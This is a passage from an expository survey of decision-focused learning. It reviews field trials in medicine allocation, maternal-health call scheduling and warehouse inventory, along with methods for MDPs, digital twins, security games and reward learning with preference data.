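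Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in the treated districts with 746 in the control districts over five quarters. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the control facilities so that their average moves in parallel with the treated average before the deployment, and attributes any later divergence to the system. Consumption in the treated districts was 19 percent higher than the method estimated it would have been without the system. They report p < 0.01 in the text, but the coefficient (0.116) and standard error (0.046) imply p ≈ 0.012 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 34 percent.

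The true uncertainty is probably larger. The calculation treats facilities as the units, but the government randomized districts, and facilities in the same district share outbreaks and delivery delays. Other ways of choosing the comparison group and filling in missing records gave estimates between 15 and 30 percent. One of these, a nationwide comparison of the allocated products with products the system did not handle, found an 18 percent increase. This supports the result because it does not depend on the five districts alone. The gain was 36 percent at hospitals and large health centres, and a statistically insignificant 10 percent at small health posts.

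Planners could overrule the system but seldom did. On a scale where 1 means identical quantities, the overlap between its advice and the actual allocations ranged from 0.89 in Pujehun district to 1 in Tonkolili. The government extended the system to all public facilities from the third quarter of 2023. The expanded system covered an estimated 2 million women and children, and its servers cost 30 dollars a month. The government made no allocation in the fourth quarter because donors had not supplied enough stock.

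### The contribution of the training loss

The 19 percent is the whole system's improvement over the old process. Besides the decision-focused step, the new system had better forecasts, the population prior, cleaner data and an optimizer, and no district used a version trained on plain squared error. The field data therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the decision-focused step.

The best evidence on that step comes from a test on held-out historical data that Chung and colleagues ran before the deployment. They set each product's supply low, at the 25th percentile of past quarters. The middle column of the table gives their results, and the last column converts them to a common scale.

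| Method | Reduction in unmet demand from switching to the full system | Implied unmet demand (spreadsheet = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 2 |
| Same system, trained on squared error | 5% | 2.1 |
| Division in proportion to population | 27% | 2.7 |
| Separate demand distribution for each facility and product | 82% | 11 |
| Three-month average, then optimization | 88% | 17 |
| StochOptForest | 92% | 25 |
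| Spreadsheet | 98% | 100 |

The implied figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded. Replacing the spreadsheet with the squared-error version removes about 98 of the 100 units of unmet demand, and the decision-focused step removes about 0.1 more. Even dividing the stock by population, with no demand forecasting, removes about 97. StochOptForest, which trains a forest directly on decision quality, did much worse than the forest trained on squared error. Chung and colleagues suggest this was because it could not share data between facilities. In this problem, pooling the data seems to have mattered far more than the choice of loss function.

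The 5 percent figure is given without a margin of error, and the test probably exaggerates the gains over the spreadsheet. If 42 percent of demand had gone unmet and the system had removed 98 percent of that, consumption would have risen by about 70 percent, not 19 percent. Requests are not the same as demand, but the gap between 70 and 19 percent is large.

### Choosing whom to call in India

A trial in India compared the two kinds of training directly. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends weekly automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but have time for only a limited number of calls each week.

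Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, model each woman as a Markov decision process with two states, engaged and not engaged. She is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The action is to phone her or not, and the reward is 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 otherwise. Choosing which of many such processes to act on, when all of them keep changing, is a restless multi-armed bandit problem.

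Finding the best schedule is computationally intractable in general, so the planner uses the Whittle index. Imagine that the planner earned a subsidy for each woman it did not phone. A woman's index is the subsidy at which phoning her and not phoning her are equally good. Setting the two values equal gives

```
index = γ · [ P(engaged next week | call) − P(engaged next week | no call) ] · [ V(engaged) − V(not engaged) ]
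```

where V is the expected discounted reward from each state with the subsidy in place. Suppose a woman who has stopped listening will resume next week with probability 0.5 if someone phones her and 0.2 if not, while a woman who is still listening will continue with probability 0.9 or 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the index is 0.59 for a woman who has stopped and 0.14 for one who is still listening. Each week the planner phones the women with the highest indices.

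A neural network predicts the transition probabilities from features such as age, income and education. Two-stage training fits them to past behaviour. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed how to train the network through the index policy instead. Once the best action in the other state is known, the two values and the index solve three linear equations, and differentiating them gives the rate at which the index changes with the transition probabilities. The choice of the top 300 women still changes in jumps, so during training a smooth policy replaces it, turning the indices into calling probabilities.

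It remains difficult to score a policy that nobody has used. Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which reweights past records by how likely the recorded actions are under the new policy compared with the old one. If women of some type had a 3 percent chance of a call under the old policy and would have a 30 percent chance under the new one, a record of such a call gets ten times the weight. This method does not require outcomes for the actions that weren't taken. But only 3 percent of the transitions in the field study's training data followed a call, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

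### The ARMMAN trial

Verma and colleagues randomly divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, chosen using indices from two-stage training in one group and decision-focused training in the other. Everyone continued to receive the automated messages. The outcome was the fall in the number of engaged women since the start, added up over ten weeks.

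| Group | Total engagement lost | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,765 | | |
| Two-stage training | 1,584 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Decision-focused training | 1,205 | 31% | 0.024 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that decision-focused training improved outcomes and two-stage training did not, but their p-values compare each method with a group that received no calls, not with the other method. The reported coefficients and p-values imply a standard error of about 0.085 weeks per woman. The two methods differ by about 0.13 weeks, so a direct comparison would have a p-value of roughly 0.13. A footnote to the significance results refers to an erratum, which is another reason for caution.

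Standard regression may not suit such a trial, because whether a woman gets a call depends on how the others in her group rank, so outcomes are not independent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024), which develops statistical methods for this kind of allocation, calls evaluating the ARMMAN trials a significant research challenge.

The two-stage result also varied between trials. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes an earlier seven-week study of 23,000 women in which a two-stage system reduced engagement losses by about 30 percent compared with usual care, as large as the decision-focused gain in the later trial. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the women, training data and number of calls differed, but they make it hard to attribute the later gap between the two methods to the training loss alone.

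As the theory would lead one to expect, the decision-focused model had a larger average error in its transition probabilities than the two-stage model over all the women (0.31 against 0.25), but a slightly smaller error for the women who would have benefited most from calls (0.35 against 0.37). It also identified 41 percent of those women, compared with 22 percent for the two-stage model. The benchmark for these figures comes from each woman's behaviour over a few weeks, which is weak evidence of how she would respond to a call.

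After a call, women in the decision-focused group listened for about 17 seconds longer per message, compared with 7 seconds in the two-stage group, a statistically significant difference. But listening time rebounds more among women who have just stopped listening, even if the calls do nothing, so a policy that picks these women will look more effective. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the randomized outcome.

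Listening to the calls is also only a step towards better health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown a link between AI-scheduled calls and health behaviour. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) later reported improvements in maternal health behaviours.

### Replenishing warehouses at JD.com

The Chinese retailer JD.com tested a neural network that outputs order quantities directly, without running an optimizer for each decision. Qi, Shi and colleagues trained it in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*. The newsvendor's quantile formula does not apply here because demand and the supplier's delivery time are both uncertain, and each order affects the stock available later.

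They calculated the training targets in hindsight, using the demand and delivery dates that followed each past order to find the best quantity. Suppose the next delivery comes ten days after this one, and each unit costs 12 a day to hold and 88 a day when it is missing. The best order covers the first nine days, because a unit for the tenth day would cost 9 × 12 = 108 to hold and save only 88. Qi and colleagues prove that this calculation is optimal even over many orders, because each order can be solved separately. The network learns to match the hindsight orders, with small added penalties for errors in its forecasts of demand and delivery time.

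Training a network to match hindsight orders is related to decision-focused learning but differs from minimizing regret. If each order covered a single day, the hindsight order would equal that day's demand. A network trained with squared error to match it would learn to order mean demand instead of the newsvendor quantile, here the 88th percentile, so the loss has to penalize shortages more than surpluses.

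In the field experiment, which ran for 30 days from 30 March 2020, the network controlled orders for 6,097 combinations of product and distribution centre. The products were tea sets or baking ingredients, seasonings and similar foods. The rest stayed on the company's existing two-step system. The marketing and retail teams volunteered products for the new system, so Qi and colleagues matched each treated combination with an untreated one that had similar demand and delivery time.

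| Measure | Existing system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost | 809.54 | 598.20 | −26.1% |
| Stockout cost | 1,027.93 | 496.34 | −51.7% |
| Total cost | 1,837.47 | 1,094.54 | −40.4% |
| Stock relative to average daily demand | 20.39 | 18.59 | −8.8% |
| Share of days out of stock | 0.26 | 0.17 | −34.6% |

All five differences are statistically significant. Holding and stockout costs both fell, so the network did more than trade one for the other by ordering more or less. But matching can correct only for the characteristics it uses, and teams that volunteered may have managed their products better in other ways.

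An earlier test on historical data suggests that predicting the order directly has a smaller effect. On 24,333 food and snack products, the network's total cost was about 9 percent below that of the best two-step method using the same kinds of forecasting network. The test used different products and a different baseline from the field experiment, so the figures need not match. But the 9 percent figure is the better guide to the value of integrating prediction and decision, because the test kept the forecasting method nearly the same.

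*JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a later model that uses its sales forecast to choose the order, so when a stock level turns out to be wrong, analysts can check whether a bad forecast caused it. The paper points out that the earlier network shared parameters between its forecast and its order but did not use the forecast to choose the order.

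## Decision-focused models of environments and of other agents

The ARMMAN planner gave each woman only two states, so a few linear equations gave the effect of each predicted probability on her index. A process with many states has no such formula for its best policy. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can find a good one, but it does not show how that policy would change if the predictions changed. Before the bandit study, Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021) calculated this change in *Learning MDPs from Features*, using the fact that a fully trained policy maximizes expected reward.

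### Differentiating through a learned policy

The training data come from several Markov decision processes. Each has observed features and recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, but some of its rewards or transition probabilities are unknown. For new processes, only the features are available. A network predicts the missing parameters θ, reinforcement learning solves the predicted process, and the recorded sequences are used to score the resulting policy. Two-stage training would instead fit θ to the recorded rewards or transitions.

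Let π stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and J(π, θ) for its expected reward in the predicted process. At the best policy, the slope of J in π is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in θ, which gives

```
dπ*/dθ = −[ ∂²J/∂π² ]⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂π∂θ
```

The second factor is how much a change in θ changes the slope of J with respect to the policy, and the first determines how far the policy must then move to reach the new maximum. This calculation works only if the policy changes smoothly with θ. In the two-route instance, suppose the planner gets a bonus for randomizing and its policy is a single number, the log-odds of taking route 1. For the prediction (3, 2.5) and a bonus weight of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the share on route 1 is 38 percent. The second derivative of J in the log-odds and its mixed derivative in the log-odds and route 1's predicted cost are both −0.235. The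 log-odds therefore fall by 1 for each unit added to that cost, and the share falls at a rate of 0.235, the same gradient that Gumbel noise gave earlier.

A neural policy with 10,000 weights has a curvature matrix ∂²J/∂π² with 100 million entries. Wang and colleagues estimate the second derivatives from k simulated sequences and approximate the curvature by a multiple of the identity matrix plus a term built from k pairs of vectors. Inverting this approximation requires inverting only a k-by-k matrix. A cruder approximation keeps only the multiple of the identity. They also apply the method to a second optimality condition, that the policy minimizes the Bellman error, which is the gap between its estimated value now and its reward plus discounted value one step later. In both versions, they keep a prediction loss with weight 0.1 in the training objective.

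The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with unknown rewards, where a fifth of the cells are cliffs with a penalty of about 10. In the second, a ranger checks one of 20 sites at a time for poachers' snares, and the model predicts how often snares appear. In the third, a health worker checks on one of five tuberculosis patients each day for 30 days, and the model predicts whether patients take their medicine. Each run used seven decision processes for training and two for testing. The recorded sequences came from either random or near-optimal behaviour. The table gives test scores averaged over 30 runs, and higher scores are better.

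| Task and records | Two-stage | Decision-focused, reward condition | Decision-focused, Bellman condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Grid, near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Snares, near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
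| Tuberculosis, near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

The decision-focused averages are higher in every row, but only the snare task with near-optimal records shows a gap several times the margin. The cruder curvature was less reliable, scoring −0.1 on the snare task with random records, below two-stage training. The scores are importance-weighted estimates of return from held-out records, minus a penalty when few records resemble the policy, and the decision-focused models were trained on this same measure. The tasks are simulated, so running the policies would have been a cleaner test.

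### Planning as a linear program with predicted dynamics

Zhao and colleagues replace reinforcement learning with the linear program over occupancy measures described at the start. They write it as

```
maximize over η ≥ 0:   r̂·η     subject to   Ĥη = μ
```

where Ĥ contains the predicted transition probabilities. Differentiating through the optimality conditions of a process with S states and A actions means solving a system with one equation per state–action pair. In their inventory task, with 36 stock levels and 31 order sizes, that is 1,116 equations.

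The linear program needs far fewer. It has one constraint per state, and a corner of its feasible set has at most as many nonzero entries as constraints. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each state also needs at least one nonzero entry. The solution therefore has exactly one per state, for the action that the policy takes there. Keeping only the columns of Ĥ for those actions leaves a square matrix B with S rows, and

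```
η_B  =  B⁻¹ μ
dη_B = −B⁻¹ (dB) η_B
```

For the inventory task, B is 36 by 36. The predicted rewards do not appear in these formulas, so the method gives a gradient for predicted transitions but not for predicted rewards, which still need smoothing or a surrogate loss.

The gradient for transitions can also point the wrong way. Suppose a delivery van earns 3 a day on a short, rough road and 2 a day on a smooth one. After a day on the rough road, it breaks down with probability 0.7 and spends the next day in repair, earning nothing. With γ = 0.9, always taking the smooth road earns a discounted total of 20, and always taking the rough one earns 18.4. Suppose the model predicts that the van never breaks down. The planner then picks the rough road, and the predicted occupancy has ten discounted days of work on it. Multiplying this occupancy by the true reward gives 30, which is more than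 any policy can earn in the real environment. Training on this product would push the predicted breakdown rate towards zero and put the van on the worse road.

Zhao and colleagues correct this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds two charges for violating the true constraints:

```
loss = −r·η̂  +  ν·(Hη̂ − μ)  +  ρ·‖Hη̂ − μ‖²
```

Here η̂ is the predicted occupancy, H holds the true transitions, and ν holds the multipliers of the true program, which are the values of starting in each state. These values are 20 for a working van and 18 for a van in repair. The faulty plan has 6.3 discounted arrivals at work that would really be at the repair shop. An arrival at the repair shop is worth 2 less, so the second term is 12.6. This term raises the loss from −30 to −17.4 before the third term is added. A correct prediction has a loss of −20.

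In general, the first two terms equal the negative of the best true value, plus the sum over states and actions of the predicted occupancy times the action's shortfall against the best action in that state. On the rough road the shortfall is 0.26 a day, which over ten days adds up to the difference of 2.6. Shortfalls are never negative, so no prediction can have a lower loss than the truth. The third term also penalizes wrong predictions of how often the policy visits each state, even when the policy is optimal. The loss therefore requires more accuracy about the dynamics than regret does.

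The loss still jumps when the policy switches, so Zhao and colleagues soften the jumps by solving eight randomly compressed versions of the constraints and averaging the solutions. Their guarantee does not cover the averaged solution. For large problems, they also train a layer that merges similar states. The table shows results for two enlarged inventory tasks with 31 order sizes, averaged over ten runs.

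| Method | Regret, 51 states | Training time | Regret, 101 states | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 24.5 ± 4.6 | 68 s | 53.8 ± 7.7 | 227 s |
| Optimality conditions with quadratic smoothing | 19.1 ± 2.2 | 3,649 s | 44.5 ± 5.8 | 34,791 s |
| Occupancy program | 23.1 ± 3.3 | 972 s | 40.7 ± 4.9 | 19,915 s |
| Occupancy program, averaged | 19.4 ± 2.4 | 898 s | 48.6 ± 5.7 | 13,791 s |
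| Occupancy program, averaged, 30 merged states | 19.2 ± 2.8 | 848 s | 39.2 ± 5.2 | 863 s |

On the larger task, the smaller matrix alone cut training time by less than half, while merging states made training 40 times as fast as with quadratic smoothing. The regret figures are less conclusive because the standard errors are large compared with the gains over two-stage training.

The gains were larger on a grid with a cliff, where the weather makes some cells slippery. In one configuration, regret fell from 14.75 with two-stage training to between 7.2 and 7.9 with merged states, and the merged versions did better in all ten runs. Most of the training examples had clear weather and all the test examples had ice, but the weather features had the same distribution in both conditions. The model therefore could not recognize the ice, and the improvement presumably came from more cautious predictions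 overall. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task with continuous states, regret fell from about 45 to about 3. The reward in CartPole does not depend on the action, so Zhao and colleagues had to add a bonus for imitating recorded actions. They also describe the program they solved as a heuristic version of the intended one.

Except on CartPole, the method needs the true rewards and transitions of every training example, because H and ν appear in the loss. Wang and colleagues' method needs only recorded sequences, which real organizations are more likely to have.

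### Value-aware and value-equivalent models

The same problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Researchers usually train the model to maximize the likelihood of the observed next states. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this likelihood does not always correlate with how well the agent controls the system. A model can be accurate on average and still fail in the few situations that the task depends on. As an initial remedy, Lambert and colleagues reweighted the training data, much as Chung and colleagues did for the medicine forecasts.

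*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites studies in which extra model accuracy improved performance less and less, but it also cites a Bayesian argument that learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal because they contain all the information that planning needs. That argument resembles the case for two-stage training when the model class is correct.

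Farahmand and colleagues proposed a loss in 2017 that penalizes a wrong prediction by its effect on estimated value, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. For each state and action, it compares the expected value of the next state under the model and under the true dynamics:

```
error(s, a) = max over V in 𝒱 of | Σ_s' [ P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) ] · V(s') |²
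```

The loss averages this error over the data. The planner's value function is unknown during training, so the loss takes the worst case over a class 𝒱 of possible value functions. An iterative version from 2018 instead uses the current estimate of the value function and alternates between updating the model and updating the estimate.

For the van, the next day is worth 20 at work and 18 in repair. Predicting a breakdown rate of 0.5 instead of 0.7 gives an error of 0.4 in the next day's expected value. If the van had the same value in either of two repair shops, confusing them would cause no error in that value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this approach with models that reconstruct camera images, which must predict pixels unrelated to the reward.

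The choice of 𝒱 determines how much of the environment the model can leave out. If 𝒱 contains every function that changes no faster than a set rate between nearby states, the error is proportional to the squared Wasserstein distance, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between states. With a class this broad, the loss penalizes nearly all errors unless the measure of distance between states already reflects value. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) acknowledges that taking the worst case makes the loss conservative, but still finds it a tighter objective than likelihood.

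*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes the set of models that such criteria cannot distinguish. A planner updates the value of a state by adding the expected reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy and value function in given sets. The true model is always in the equivalent set, which shrinks as more policies and functions are added. With 10 states and 2 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. By the paper's bound, requiring correct updates for both actions and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 100 free numbers. Requiring them for 10 functions leaves none, so only the true model remains.

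Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They compared maximum likelihood with value equivalence on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and cart-pole, using models of limited capacity trained on data from random actions. Value equivalence generally led to better policies, most clearly when the models were small. They conjecture that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, but acknowledge that this explanation ignores many details. Both kinds of model fitted the reward by squared error, so the experiments provide little evidence about learning rewards.

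Value equivalence is stricter than zero regret. For the van, predicted breakdown rates of 0.5 and 0.9 both misjudge the next day's value by 0.4. At 0.9 the planner still picks the smooth road and has no regret, but at 0.5 it picks the rough road and loses 1.6. Similarly, doubling every predicted reward would make every value wrong without changing the plan. A value-aware model therefore has to preserve the value of each outcome, while a model trained on regret only has to preserve what separates the best plan from the others. The stricter requirement is useful because, as *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) notes, a model with zero loss can replace the real environment when the planner updates its values.

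*λ-models* (2023) reports that value-aware losses alone can be insufficient for stable learning, especially with continuous states and actions, and that adding an auxiliary loss greatly improves performance.

### Digital twins that rank policies

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, such as a patient or a factory, that people use to compare plans. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trains twins to rank a given list of candidate policies correctly. It proves that if no twin in the model class matches the real system, the twin with the lowest simulation error ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward. The theorem does not show how often this happens for the rewards and policies that people care about.

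In one of their examples, an action a changes the state by a − a³ plus noise, while the twin assumes a change of β·a. With actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the least-squares value of β is about −0.35. But among the three candidate actions, −0.58, 0 and 0.58, a larger action leads to a higher state, so the least-squares twin ranks them in reverse. A twin with a positive β fits the whole range worse but ranks the three actions correctly.

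The true value of each policy is usually unknown, so the method estimates it from recorded data with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict the long-run reward of following a given policy. It then adds a ranking loss:

```
ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of  tanh(Δ/α) · tanh(Δ̂/α)
```

Δ is the estimated difference in value between two policies, Δ̂ is the same difference in the twin's simulations, and tanh maps each to a value between −1 and 1. Pairs of policies with nearly equal values contribute little to the ranking loss. In the main experiments, this loss has a weight of 0.1 and ordinary simulation error has a weight of 0.9, so the twin keeps most of its general accuracy.

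Amad and van der Schaar tested this on six simulated control tasks with five types of network. When they chose the policy that looked best in the twin, average regret was 4.08 with ordinary training and 1.88 with the ranking loss, though the ranking loss raised squared prediction error by 17 percent. Much of the improvement comes from the value estimates, since fitted Q-evaluation alone had lower regret than the twin on three of the six tasks. The twin's advantage is that a user can inspect its simulations. Amad and van der Schaar also adapted the 2022 value-gradient method to recorded data, and it had higher regret than ordinary training on all six tasks. That comparison favours the twins, because the paper reports the best of the five network types for each task.

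In a simulated cancer treatment task, the ranking loss cut regret from 59.6 to 27.0 for five treatment plans but raised prediction error by 2 percent. For 11 policies that the twin had not seen in training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, with standard errors of about 18. Both tests used the reward from training, and a twin that ranks plans well under one reward may rank them poorly under another.

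### Attackers in security games

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender first decides how to spread limited protection over a set of targets, and an attacker then chooses one. For example, rangers plan patrols and poachers then decide where to set snares. The defender needs a model of the attacker's choices. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how much data is needed to learn such a model accurately and gave guarantees for a defender who plans with it. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, trained the model to improve the defender's results rather than its predictive accuracy.

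In their example, an attacker and a defender both value three targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender can protect one at a time. The defender's best plan is to protect each of the first two half the time. Estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lead to this plan. Estimates of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 have 1/25 of the squared error, but they lead the defender to protect the third target some of the time. The attacker still prefers the first two, and an attack on either succeeds with probability 0.56 instead of 0.5.

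The direction of an error matters too. Suppose two targets are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the attacker. The estimates (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally accurate, but attacks succeed 80 percent of the time under the first and 40 percent under the second. Perrault and colleagues prove that when the defender values both targets equally, it is better to underestimate the attacker's interest in the more attractive one, but when the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, it is better to overestimate it.

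Past data show how attackers responded to past patrols but not how they would have responded to others. In a route problem, the cost of a road does not depend on the driver's forecast, but here the defender's plan changes the attacker's behaviour. Perrault and colleagues fill the gap with a standard model of imperfectly rational attackers:

```
probability of attacking target i   ∝   exp( w · coverage_i + attractiveness_i )
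```

The weight w is negative, and they estimate it separately. Given w, past attack frequencies reveal each target's attractiveness, and the formula then predicts the response to any coverage. With w = −4, for example, raising a target's coverage from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts its odds of attack, relative to a target whose coverage is unchanged, to 30 percent of their previous value. The quality of the training signal therefore depends on the accuracy of this formula. The defender's problem is not convex, so they approximate it near the solver's answer with a quadratic program and differentiate that.

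Game-focused training gave the defender better results than two-stage training in simulations with 8 or 24 targets, 100 features per target, 50 training games and five observed attacks per game. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and a two-stage model tuned for small samples did better when there were few features. In the earlier theory, scarce data favour two-stage training, but that theory describes large samples and models with few parameters, whereas these simulations trained a network with 100 features per target on only 250 observed attacks.

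Perrault and colleagues also used data from an earlier experiment in which people played the attacker, with 44 games of each size (8 and 24 targets) and 30 to 45 attacks per game. When they varied the number of attacks per game used in training, the improvement of decision-focused training over the tuned two-stage model peaked at 28 percent with 8 targets and 66 percent with 24. The 66 percent peak came with one attack per game. When they varied the number of training games, the improvement with 8 targets peaked at 33 percent. The difference was statistically significant for 24 targets and borderline for 8. The two-stage model did not catch up on these data as the training set grew. Perrault and colleagues point to influences that the model leaves out, such as a target's position on the screen. The theory favours decision-focused training under this kind of misspecification.

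The game-focused model predicted the human attacks less accurately than the two-stage model, with 2 to 20 percent higher cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error). In simulation, its errors were smaller on the targets that contributed most to the defender's losses and larger on the rest, whereas the two-stage model's errors did not vary with a target's importance. Perrault and colleagues also tested whether game-focused training helps by handling uncertainty about the attacker better. The results suggested otherwise, because the game-focused model's advantage was larger when the two-stage model was already accurate.

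No one played against the new defences. The test scored them using the attack formula, with target values fitted to the human data, so it cannot show how people would respond to coverage unlike what they had seen. The later ARMMAN trial did test this kind of training with people, using a model of how women respond to phone calls.

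## Reward learning written as a predict-then-optimize problem

In the security games, the defender planned with a model of the attacker's preferences, whereas reward learning models the preferences of the people the agent serves. Developers estimate a reward function from human judgements or demonstrations instead of writing one by hand. They usually fit a reward model to the human data and then train a policy on that model, which is two-stage training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists one benefit of this separation as being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation. That benefit depends on whether a reward model that scores well also leads to a good policy.

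### Rewards as negative costs

When the agent knows the transition probabilities, its possible occupancy measures form a known polytope and a policy's value is R·η, as explained at the start. Let η* be the occupancy of the best policy, and η̂ that of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward R̂. The regret of planning with R̂ is

```
R·η* − R·η̂   =   (−R)·η̂ − (−R)·η*
```

The right-hand side is the SPO loss, c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c), with c = −R and ĉ = −R̂.

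| Predict-then-optimize | Reward learning with known dynamics |
|---|---|
| True costs c | The true reward, with its sign reversed |
| Predicted costs ĉ | The learned reward, with its sign reversed |
| Feasible set S | The occupancy measures of all policies |
| Decision w*(ĉ) | The occupancy of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward |
| Normal cone | All rewards that share an optimal policy |
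| Features x | Whatever distinguishes one task from another, such as a user's request |

The earlier results for linear costs therefore apply. For example, if an agent is unsure which of several reward functions is the true one and can learn nothing more before acting, it does best on average by planning with their mean.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test for whether two rewards have the same optimal policies. R̂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

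```
R̂(s, a) + γ·E[Ψ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)     for every state s and action a
```

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R. Ψ is then the best value attainable from each state under R̂. In the delivery-van example from the previous section, the best value is 20 for a working van and 18 for one in repair. The rough road, with a true reward of 3, remains the worse choice as long as its learned reward is below 20 − 0.9 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 18) = 3.26. Overestimating this reward by 0.2, or underestimating it by any amount, does no harm, but overestimating it by 0.3 changes the plan.

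### Three plans

Developers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as parcels delivered and energy saved, and learn only the weights. A plan's value is then the weighted sum of its expected discounted total for each feature. The weights take the place of R, and the feature totals replace η. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.9) and three plans are available.

| Weights | Plan A, totals (1, 0) | Plan B, totals (0, 1) | Plan C, totals (0.4, 0.4) | Squared error | Regret |
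|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.76 | | |
| Learned (0.95, 1) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| Learned (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.81 | 0 |

The weights (0.95, 1) are close to the true ones but reverse the order of A and B, so the agent picks B and loses 0.1. The weights (3, 0) have 385 times the squared error and leave out the second feature, but they lead the agent to the best plan. The true weights are close to the border between A and B, where the two weights are equal and positive. Plan C is best only when both weights are negative and neither is more than 1.5 times the other.

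The zero regret of (3, 0) depends on plan A being available. Without it, the agent would prefer C to B and lose 0.14.

The SPO+ loss is 0.2 for (0.95, 1) and 0 for (3, 0). Training on it would raise the first weight and lower the second until the agent picked A. But computing regret or SPO+ requires the true weights, which are unknown in reward learning.

### Comparisons instead of costs

A training example for the route problem contains the true costs, (2, 3). In reward learning, an example usually contains two trajectories, or segments of them, and a record of which one a person preferred. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, report that nearly all recent work of this kind assumes the same logistic formula for people's choices. It is the Bradley–Terry model:

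```
P(trajectory 1 preferred to 2)  =  1 / (1 + e^(−β·(G₁ − G₂)))
```

G is the total reward along a trajectory, and β measures how consistently people choose the trajectory with the higher G. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

With β = 1, a person whose true weights are (1, 0.9) prefers plan A to plan B only 52.5 percent of the time. A's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 comparisons of these two plans. With unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, the true weights fit best. The weights (0.95, 1) have an average loss 0.0014 above the minimum, and the weights (3, 0) have an average loss 0.42 above it. The weights that lead to the wrong plan therefore fit the labels better than the weights that lead to the right one, because (3, 0) greatly exaggerates how often people would prefer A.

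Computing regret requires the cost vector, and SPO+ also requires the best decision, but no single label contains either. Substituting the learned reward for the true one doesn't help, because the planner chooses the decision that is optimal under the learned reward, so the regret would always be zero. Liu points out that the usual shortcut in decision-focused training, dropping the cost of the best decision from the loss, is valid only when the costs are fully observed.

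Waiting doesn't reveal the missing costs either. A company that forecasts a price or a demand can compare the forecast with what happened, and a driver learns at least the cost of the route taken. Carrying out plan B reveals its feature totals but not what they are worth. People can make more comparisons, but developers have to interpret them through the same model of human choice. In experiments, researchers usually get around this by writing the true reward themselves. Knox and colleagues, for example, used a known reward to generate some of their preference data, hid it during learning, and then used it to score the policies.

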